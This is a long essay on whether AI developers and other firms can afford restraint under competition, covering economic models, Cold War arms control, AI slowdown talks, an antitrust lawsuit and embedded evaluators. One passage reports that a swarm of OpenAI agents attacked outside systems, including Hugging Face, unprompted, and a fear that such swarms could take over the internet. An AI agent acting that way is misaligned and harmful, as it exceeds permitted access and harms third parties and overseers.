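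In late February 2026, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon still accepted some limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted. It is less clear how much of Claude's work OpenAI took over.

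The government issued the designation under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on the two versions. In August, a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

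### Which kinds of restraint lasted

Companies continued to hold back when they could foresee a limit to the cost. Anthropic could staff its security teams and run its classifiers while it continued to sell Claude, and OpenAI could replace one model with another within weeks. Such safeguards and short delays resemble the small cuts in automation that a firm in the layoff model can afford alone. Anthropic's promise to pause for as long as it took was like a large cut, and the company dropped the promise before incurring the cost of a pause.

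The Pentagon dispute fits this pattern less well, because competitive pressure alone did not determine what Anthropic did. The company could not have known how far the government would go, and in October it was still fighting the designation in court. Its reasons may have included conviction and a wish to keep employees and customers who chose the company for its principles.

A company can also keep its limits without changing the result. Anthropic's classifiers make Claude harder to misuse whatever other developers do, although someone determined to cause harm can look for a less protected model. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the uses the company objected to only to the extent that the Pentagon respected that refusal, and the Pentagon could still buy AI from OpenAI. These are only a few cases, from two rich companies near the front of the field, and none includes a long pause by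 a developer whose rivals kept going.

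## When can one actor's restraint still work?

Restraint is hard for the two translation agencies because they sell the same service, compete on price and have little to fall back on. Many firms and public bodies that hand work to AI are under less pressure. Some can afford to hold back alone, and for a few it is the most profitable choice.

### Room to spare

The economist William Baumol argued that firms can't sustain voluntary virtue in a perfectly competitive market. In such a market, many firms sell an identical product, and the price falls until it just covers the lowest cost of making it. A firm that spends 2% more than its rivals to behave better can't raise its price, because its customers would leave, so it loses money until it drops the extra spending or closes. Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, also propose that perfect competition encourages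 lower-quality products.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes a milder version, in which firms start to give in to competition long before they face ruin. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises, so competition that lowers incomes can spread unethical practices even if no one becomes greedier. One of his cases is child labour. A hypothetical workshop makes 100,000 pairs of shoes a year at a cost of $9 a pair and sells them for $10. Its owner could save $1 a pair by hiring children, but he already earns $100,000 a year and would rather not. Then his rivals hire children, and the price drops to $9.50. The owner's income halves, but refusing to hire children still costs him $100,000 a year, so he is less willing to refuse. At $8.80 he loses $20,000 a year and must hire children or close.

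Shleifer thinks protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand earns it extra profit. If avoiding child labour adds $1 to the cost of each pair of shoes, a brand that makes $20 a pair would give up only 5% of its profit. Universities with large endowments can also resist commercial pressure, though he expects competition for professors and students to weaken even the richest universities' resistance. He expects moral appeals to fail when competitors have no extra profit or endowment to draw on. He doesn't count on customers either, because most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them.

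Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, intense competition doesn't change the behaviour of profitable suppliers that care about consequences, although it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical firms. To see how behaviour could stay the same, suppose a firm's scruples raise its price slightly, and it loses 10 customers who would each have brought in $100 of profit. If stronger competition doubles the number who leave but halves the profit on each, the firm still loses $1,000. Thin margins therefore don't rule out modest restraint. But no firm can keep spending more on restraint than it earns, and Baumol's argument holds for restraint of that kind.

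A firm can have slack without market power. It may have a long lead over its competitors, or an owner, such as a family or foundation, that accepts a lower return than other shareholders would. Public bodies often have the most slack. A court that keeps human judges may have a longer backlog than one that uses AI, but it won't lose its cases to a faster court. Someone who thinks people should decide on bail can simply ask the court to keep human judges. Slack only makes restraint possible, though, and a rich company can also use it to race faster.

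### Restraint that pays for itself

The monopolist in the layoff model holds back because it bears all of the lost sales itself. A firm with rivals can also have reason to hold back if it bears enough of the harm it causes. Suppose Agency A translates dosage instructions, and AI saves it $2,000 per contract. If one AI translation in 500 leads to a $1.5 million settlement, the expected cost is $3,000 per contract, and A should keep its translators whatever B does. But if only one injured patient in three can prove that the translation was at fault, the expected cost drops to $1,000 and automating becomes profitable again, even though patients face the same risk.

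Restraint can also attract staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, had left OpenAI for a similar job at Anthropic, when top AI researchers were reportedly getting pay packages of up to $10 million. The magazine took the move as a sign that a commitment to safety might become an advantage in hiring. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong post, argues that safety failed as a selling point with customers, who disliked preachy models and preferred companies that moved fast. Both could be right, since researchers and customers want different things.

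Some researchers want to be at the frontier and win, as Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview, and a company that slows down loses its appeal to them. A reputation for care may therefore help a company recruit only as long as it keeps up with its competitors.

### Small steps that rivals can see

An actor that can't safely hold back for long may still be able to go first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States reduce tension with the Soviet Union through a series of unilateral steps. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. The government would announce each one beforehand, invite the Soviets to respond in kind, and continue for a considerable time even if they didn't respond at once.

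President Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such tests. The United States gave up little by holding back, because it had finished a large series of tests the year before and could still test underground. Its restraint was also easy to check, since other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away. The speech was only part of the reason for the treaty, because negotiations had gone on for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

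An actor also needs less trust if it starts with a small step. In the agencies' assurance game, A must be about 87% sure of B's cooperation before it commits to its translators for a year. Suppose instead that both agencies have automated, and A goes back to translators for one month and lets B check. If B doesn't follow, A has lost about $11,000 and can automate again. If B does follow, A earns about $4,000 a month more than before, or $46,000 over the next eleven months. The trial is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a 24% chance that B will follow.

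In the prisoner's dilemma, B would take the extra contracts, and A would have spent $11,000 to find that out. The figures also depend on A being able to switch back and forth for free. If its translators have found other jobs, or it has signed a three-year contract for the AI system, the first step is no longer small.

President Nixon took a bigger step in November 1969 when he renounced biological weapons. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

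The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. Secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, but military planners doubted that they would be reliable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons. The writer Ed Regis suggested that Nixon was reacting to a 1968 accident in Utah, when a nerve gas test killed 3,000 sheep. *Biological warfare*, a review of Regis's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that nerve gas is a chemical weapon. The reviewer finds it more plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, the United States gained by discouraging everyone from making them, and its restraint was close to self-interest.

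The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no system of inspections, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

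So the first step helped to produce a treaty but didn't make the Soviet Union comply. The United States could accept that because its safety had never depended on Soviet restraint in biological weapons. Anyone who goes first to win a response needs to be able to see that response, as Kennedy could.

AI development looks more like work in a biological laboratory than an atmospheric nuclear test, because outsiders can't easily observe it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Rivals therefore can't easily verify that a developer has stopped a training run unless it lets an outsider check.

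### Making restraint cheaper for everyone

One company can also change its rivals' payoffs by finding a cheaper way to be careful and publishing it. Suppose a check for dangerous requests costs each of five developers $50 million a year and saves each of them $10 million in complaints and lawsuits, so none would run it for profit. Then one developer spends $30 million on a method that does the same job for $8 million a year, and gives it away. Each of the five now gains $2 million a year by using it, even if they have no agreement and don't trust one another. The inventor needs 15 years to earn back its $30 million, so it must have spare money or some motive other than profit.

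Karnofsky thinks a frontier company can do a lot of good this way, and compares it with a campaign in which animal advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. A few protesters were often enough to win a promise, and other companies soon followed. He estimates that companies kept at least half of the pledges. He says the campaign worked only because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals noticeably. He doesn't expect cheap measures to bring the risk from AI down to a low level, which he thinks would require government policy. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it.

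Published evidence can change a rival's decision too. A company that underestimates how much accidents will harm it may race when holding back would be in its interest. If another developer shows that a common training method produces models that deceive their users, the first company can correct its estimate at no cost. But safety research can also help rivals build more capable models, and the faster progress may cancel some of the benefit.

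*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a company make a much larger contribution by ending its frontier model development and spending its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out. The post argues that plenty of this research can be done on existing models. Karnofsky replies that a company can reduce some risks only if it stays competitive at the frontier. Even if he is wrong, the money might run out quickly, because it comes largely from investors and customers who are paying for better models.

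### "If I don't, someone else will"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover distinguished the claim that someone else would do the same harm from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter.

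Glover rejected the claim about small shares with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit did, yet all the villagers go hungry. The claim about replacement is harder to dismiss for someone who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover does. If a replacement would certainly do exactly the same thing, refusing prevents nothing directly, and the case for refusing has to rest on side effects, such as the example it sets.

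But replacement is rarely complete. When Agency A keeps its translators after B has automated, B takes 30 of A's 50 contracts, so the excuse is true of 60% of A's work. People still translate the other 20 contracts. Karnofsky himself expects that if everyone who shares his fears left the AI industry, progress would slow slightly. He thinks this would be a bad trade, because the people who remained would care less about the danger.

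Other philosophers reply that the excuse fails even when replacement is complete. Williams held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, which we can't hand over to whoever would have done it instead. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argued that people who knowingly take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if it would have happened without them. This explains why we still blame a getaway driver whom the robbers could easily have replaced. But refusing to take part doesn't help the victims in such cases, and it may leave them worse off if a more zealous chemist gets the job George turned down.

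The argument became a practical one for AI researchers in autumn 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, wrote an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument that each company or country must build advanced AI before a less moral rival does, because none of them is prepared to build it safely. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design.

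*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that frontier companies mainly produce more capable models, and that people who join to work only on safety misunderstand the companies' priorities.

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, gives the best answer from the other side. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. He also knows that people easily abuse that argument, for example when they want to be "part of the action".

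Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he isn't sure, and he bases his decision to work there more on whether his own work does good. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, by default, to add to the harm, but he thinks the right job can outweigh this. An AI company can study dangerous behaviour in its newest models, share the evidence and support regulation. Leaving wouldn't set an example for rivals who plan to continue whatever anyone else does. He allows that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and he is wary of any plan that relies on it to do good when that would cripple its business.

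The case for leaving depends on a person's role and how easily the company can replace them. A safety researcher who is easy to replace loses little by leaving, because the company will fill the post and the researcher can work on safety elsewhere. One who is hard to replace has the best reason to stay, provided the company acts on their findings. Among engineers who make models more capable, those who are hardest to replace would slow the race most by leaving. Bengio's advice is therefore most persuasive for people whose warnings the company ignores, and for engineers with rare skills.

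People who stay at an AI company can still speak out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key safety staff who were still there publicly endorsed his warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Benton left because he thought outside checks could change the companies' incentives. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped between giving way to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm.

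### What "we cannot afford to" means

A company that says it can't afford to hold back should be able to say how much it would lose, how soon, who would bear the loss and whether it could recover. The answers vary a great deal:

| Choice | How much? | How soon? | Who loses? | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm in the layoff model automates 64% of its tasks instead of 65% | About $2,500 a year | Over the year | Its owners | Yes |
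| Agency A keeps its translators after B automates | $130,000 of a possible $250,000 a year | When B cuts its price | Its owner | Only if clients come back |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A few weeks' sales of a new model | At once | Its owners and waiting customers | Largely, with the next model |
| The United States gives up biological weapons | Weapons it hardly needed | Over a few years | Its armed forces | Yes, by restarting the programme |
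| A frontier developer pauses until its safeguards are ready, however long that takes | Possibly its place among the leaders | Probably within months | Its owners and staff, and the public if careless rivals take over | Doubtful |

Agency A's owner would still make $120,000 a year if she kept her translators, so at first "cannot afford to" means that she would rather not earn less. She really could not afford to keep them if she owed the bank $130,000 a year, or if Agency B kept cutting its price. For the frontier developer, the most serious loss is the loss to the public, which is also the hardest to check.

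The people who answer these questions often have money at stake. Carlsmith points out that employees with shares in an AI company lose money when they choose safety over sales, and that its leaders have the most shares and the most influence. He accepted shares himself but plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. A director without shares, or an outside evaluator with access to the accounts, could answer more credibly. They could start by counting how many customers left when the company last delayed a release, and how many came back.

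## Can rivals agree among themselves to hold back?

A company that can't afford to hold back alone may be able to afford it if its rivals hold back too, and the most direct way to arrange that is a pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate what a pact would do in their layoff model. Suppose M of the N firms choose one automation rate to maximise their combined profit. They count the sales that members cost one another but ignore the sales they cost everyone else, so their best rate is

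α = (s − Mℓ/N)/k.

For the seven firms in the earlier example, this comes to 0.70 − 0.05M. A pact of four firms would stop at 50%, and only a pact of all seven would reach 35%, the rate that maximises joint profit. Firms outside the pact stay at 65%, since their best rate doesn't depend on what the others do.

The next table uses the model's profit formula to show how much more each firm earns per year than it would without a pact, assuming 1,000 positions per firm at $50,000 a year. The last column is for a member that quits while the others continue the pact at the rate that suits their smaller group.

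| Firms in the pact | Members' rate | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | A member that quits would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | $62,500 | $250,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | $250,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 | 50% | $562,500 | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |
| 5 | 45% | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 6 | 40% | $1,562,500 | $3,750,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 7 | 35% | $2,250,000 | (no outsiders) | $3,750,000 |

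Any pact helps its members, but it helps outsiders more. With four members, each member gains 0.011 per position and each outsider gains 0.030. A member that quits a pact of four still benefits from the restraint of the other three, automates as much as it likes and ends up $187,500 a year better off than if it had stayed. Pacts of four or more therefore break up unless something stops members from leaving. A pact of three barely survives, but it lowers the average rate across the sector only from 65% to 61%.

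Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that bargaining could produce the full pact, because automating remains each firm's dominant strategy. The harm from each automated task is also spread across rivals, costing each only $2,500 in the example, so none has much reason to negotiate. Ronald Coase, the economist who showed that private bargains can sometimes solve such problems, accepted that bargaining breaks down when there are many parties. Retaliation is also a weak deterrent when automation is hard to see and can't be undone.

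Some of these obstacles are smaller for frontier developers, because there are only a few such companies and each one's releases matter a great deal to the others. But rivals can't easily monitor one another's training runs, and punishing a company that breaks a pact doesn't take away what it has already built.

### The slowdown talks of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possible automation of AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company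 Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

The statement did not commit any company to slowing down, and the signatories gave up very little by signing it. Still, they asked for tools that could one day restrain their own employers.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the plan he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

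His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but made the limits depend on others. This fits its earlier choices, because a company can host a few evaluators alone with little disadvantage but might lose its place at the frontier by slowing down alone.

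The replies came quickly, according to a later lawsuit summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Within about an hour, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed his company to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

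These statements supported a slowdown, but only the promise about evaluators was specific. None of the quoted replies specifies what pace would be slow enough, when a limit would begin, or what a company would do if another ignored the limit. Such statements could still help in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei had also wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them by issuing a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

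In Washington, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy, and asked why company leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. One answer, based on the collective action trap, is that each company loses less under a rule that binds them all than by holding back alone. A more cynical answer is that heavy rules keep smaller competitors out. Meanwhile, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

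### The lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting output and quality, just as a cartel does. They want triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

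These plaintiffs say that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than competition would have made it, whereas most antitrust plaintiffs complain that a price went up. Suppose a $20 subscription would have bought a model worth $30 a month to its user, but because of a slowdown it buys one worth $26. The plaintiffs' lawyers would call the $4 difference a quality-adjusted overcharge. They concede that no effect has yet appeared in any product, because development takes months and the alleged agreement dates only from September. They argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies have reason to invest in and release.

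*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If a court accepts that reasoning, companies that discuss a slowdown openly will have given their opponents better evidence than companies that discuss it in private.

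A court would first have to find an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that suggest an agreement, since rivals often act alike without one. The companies can point out that the public replies set no limit on anyone's speed. That could be a good legal defence, but it would also mean the talks had not committed anyone to slowing down.

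The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. A company in a prisoner's dilemma must then either slow down alone and fall behind its rivals, or ask for a law that it can't pass itself.

According to Levine's account of the case, updated on 3 October, all four companies had received the complaint but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October. No court had ruled on the claims or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December 2026.

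### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit began, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" was the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that a company should have when it trains and deploys frontier models:

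| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering systems without permission |
| An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes the problems |

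The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the president's anger, but would not break any law.

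None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A company could comply fully and still race, so the accord doesn't carry out the second step of Amodei's plan. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both descriptions are fair, because under the accord each company is to look after its own systems, and the competition between them is unchanged.

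It may still make a later agreement easier. Rivals could come to trust information from outside auditors, and regular meetings give the companies a place to negotiate. But the president's signature doesn't change the Sherman Act. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from government officials would not have given them immunity.

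### Must antitrust law change?

Under antitrust law, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If two developers share a method for detecting deceptive models, the rule of reason probably applies and they have a good case, but if they agree not to release a better model before June, they are much closer to a cartel.

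Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance from enforcement agencies. Several thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate safety cooperation, and one suggested working through a standard-setting organisation. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition.

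One tool they recommended is a business review letter. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. A favorable reply would reassure cautious company lawyers, but it wouldn't have stopped *Buist*, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the Justice Department intends. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from such a suit.

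Supporters of changing antitrust law worry that it discourages useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that the perception of legal risk alone can deter them. It proposes safe harbours, which would protect defined kinds of cooperation from antitrust claims, and suggests the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as a model.

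Opponents reply that an exemption would protect a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Companies that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their models could also discuss prices, customers and how to deal with a cheaper newcomer. Even an honest pact can cost outsiders money. If both translation agencies kept their translators, their clients would miss out on $300,000 a year in savings. In the layoff model, a pact to automate less also raises prices, because the firms produce as much as before and people have more to spend.

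Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different conduct in mind. The case for relying on existing law is good for joint testing and shared research but weaker for a limit on speed. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined that question in June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, and warned that antitrust law might stand in the way.

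A 1978 Supreme Court decision shows the difficulty. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court refused to consider that defence, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are left to Congress. Because of this case, one of the Chamber's experts doubts that courts may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Developers who say that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

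Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption that lets companies agree on a fixed list of safety measures for a few years. It could require them to publish every agreement, have a government official attend their meetings, and keep price-fixing illegal. This would ease some of the concern about a cartel, but it would not stop a company from breaking or leaving the agreement.

### When a conditional promise is worth something

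A company can avoid holding back alone by making a conditional commitment, like Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions. Crowdfunding is similar, because backers pay only if enough others pledge. To make such a promise credible, a company has to say what triggers its commitment, how many others must take part and how everyone will know who has complied.

The trigger for holding back should leave little room for argument. "When our models become dangerous" is a poor trigger, because the company that has to stop also decides what counts as dangerous. "When a training run uses more than a certain amount of computing power" is easier to check, but computing power may be a poor measure of danger. Anthropic found that even its carefully written thresholds became hard to judge once its models came near them.

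The number of participants matters because it changes what a firm loses by refusing. Suppose the pact in the layoff model takes effect only if all seven firms sign, and ends for everyone if one leaves. A firm then can't benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself. If the other six have signed, it gains $2.25 million a year by signing and nothing by refusing, so signing is its best choice.

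The drawback is that any single firm that prefers the race can veto the pact. If the threshold is five, two firms can refuse without blocking it. But each outsider would then gain $2.5 million a year and each member only $1 million, so every firm would like to be one of the two that stay out. The firms may spend a long time waiting for one another to sign.

The threat to end the pact must also be believable. If one of the seven firms leaves, the other six still earn about $1.56 million more a year by keeping the pact than by ending it. They will be tempted to keep it, and a firm that expects this has good reason to leave. The contract should therefore end automatically when a firm leaves.

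How quickly verification must catch cheating depends on how much a firm can gain before it is caught. In the layoff model, a firm that secretly breaks a pact among all seven firms gains $2.25 million a year until the others find out, and loses the same amount every year after they retaliate. If the firm values each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's, cheating is profitable only if it stays hidden for about seven years, so an annual audit would be more than enough to deter it.

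In a race to build the most capable AI, an annual audit could come too late. A developer that trains in secret for six months may gain a lead that its rivals can't close, and then it has no reason to fear punishment. The faster AI progresses, the sooner rivals need to detect secret training.

Experiments suggest that handing a decision to a machine in advance is another way to make a promise stick. In *Delegation to Artificial Agents Fosters Prosocial Behaviors in the Collective Risk Dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), groups paid into a common fund, and if a group missed its target, its members were likely to lose the money they had kept. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when the players chose artificial agents to play for them. The agents worked as commitment devices because players could no longer give in to temptation halfway through or react in anger to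 someone else's low contribution. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), people who programmed a self-driving car beforehand also cooperated more than people who made each decision as it came up.

The benefit depends on nobody being able to change the program. A company can replace its AI agent at any time, so its rivals would need proof that it still uses the agent they were shown. The players in the first experiment also wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people, and companies with the same prejudice might not trust the arrangement.

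### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They would work inside a developer, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

A third-party evaluator can also spare rivals from having to inspect each other directly. OpenAI would not let Anthropic's staff read its research plans, and exchanging plans would look bad in an antitrust case. The evaluator can read both companies' plans and tell each only whether the other is within the agreed limit.

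In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* that six evaluators from METR now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

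| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has embedded access | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can examine | Access similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| The company's say over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

METR now works inside both companies, so it could compare them by the same standard. A pact would need similar access at every developer that matters. Agency A needed to be 87% sure that its one rival would hold back. To be that sure of four rivals at once, a company would have to be about 97% sure of each. One developer without credible evaluators could keep the others' confidence below 87%, however open the others were.

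The evaluators also have a reason to be tactful about what they find, because both companies grant them access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The right to publish helps, and a law guaranteeing access would help more. The right to request a delay matters more for a report that a company has broken a pact than for a general safety report, since the company's rivals would need that news quickly.

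For now, the evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety practices, but they can't certify that it is keeping to a common speed limit because the companies haven't agreed on one.

### One contract for all employers

Workers can sometimes restrain automation when rival firms can't agree to do so, but in the layoff model, bargaining at one firm achieves only a little. If its employees win $10,000 in severance for each automated task, the firm has less reason to automate and the people it lays off have more to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that such payments narrow the over-automation wedge without closing it. Workers at one firm have no standing to bargain over the sales that its rivals lose. If workers at all seven firms won the same payment, the wedge would shrink from 30 percentage points to 21.

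A union that represents workers at every firm can demand the same limit on automation from all of them. No employer then has to fear that a competitor will undercut it with machines the contract forbids. American dockworkers have such a contract, negotiated between the International Longshoremen's Association and the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators at ports from Maine to Texas. Tens of thousands of union members went on strike for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 they ratified a six-year contract that runs until 30 September 2030. It raises wages by 62% and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals, but allows employers to introduce semi-automated equipment, subject to job protections.

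This contract has most of what the AI companies' talks lacked. It covers all the competing employers in the alliance at once and has a fixed term. The union can easily verify compliance because its members work at the terminals and would notice a crane without an operator. A breach could lead to costly arbitration or a stoppage. American law largely exempts genuine collective bargaining from antitrust suits, so a union contract can include a limit that might be illegal if the employers had agreed on it by themselves.

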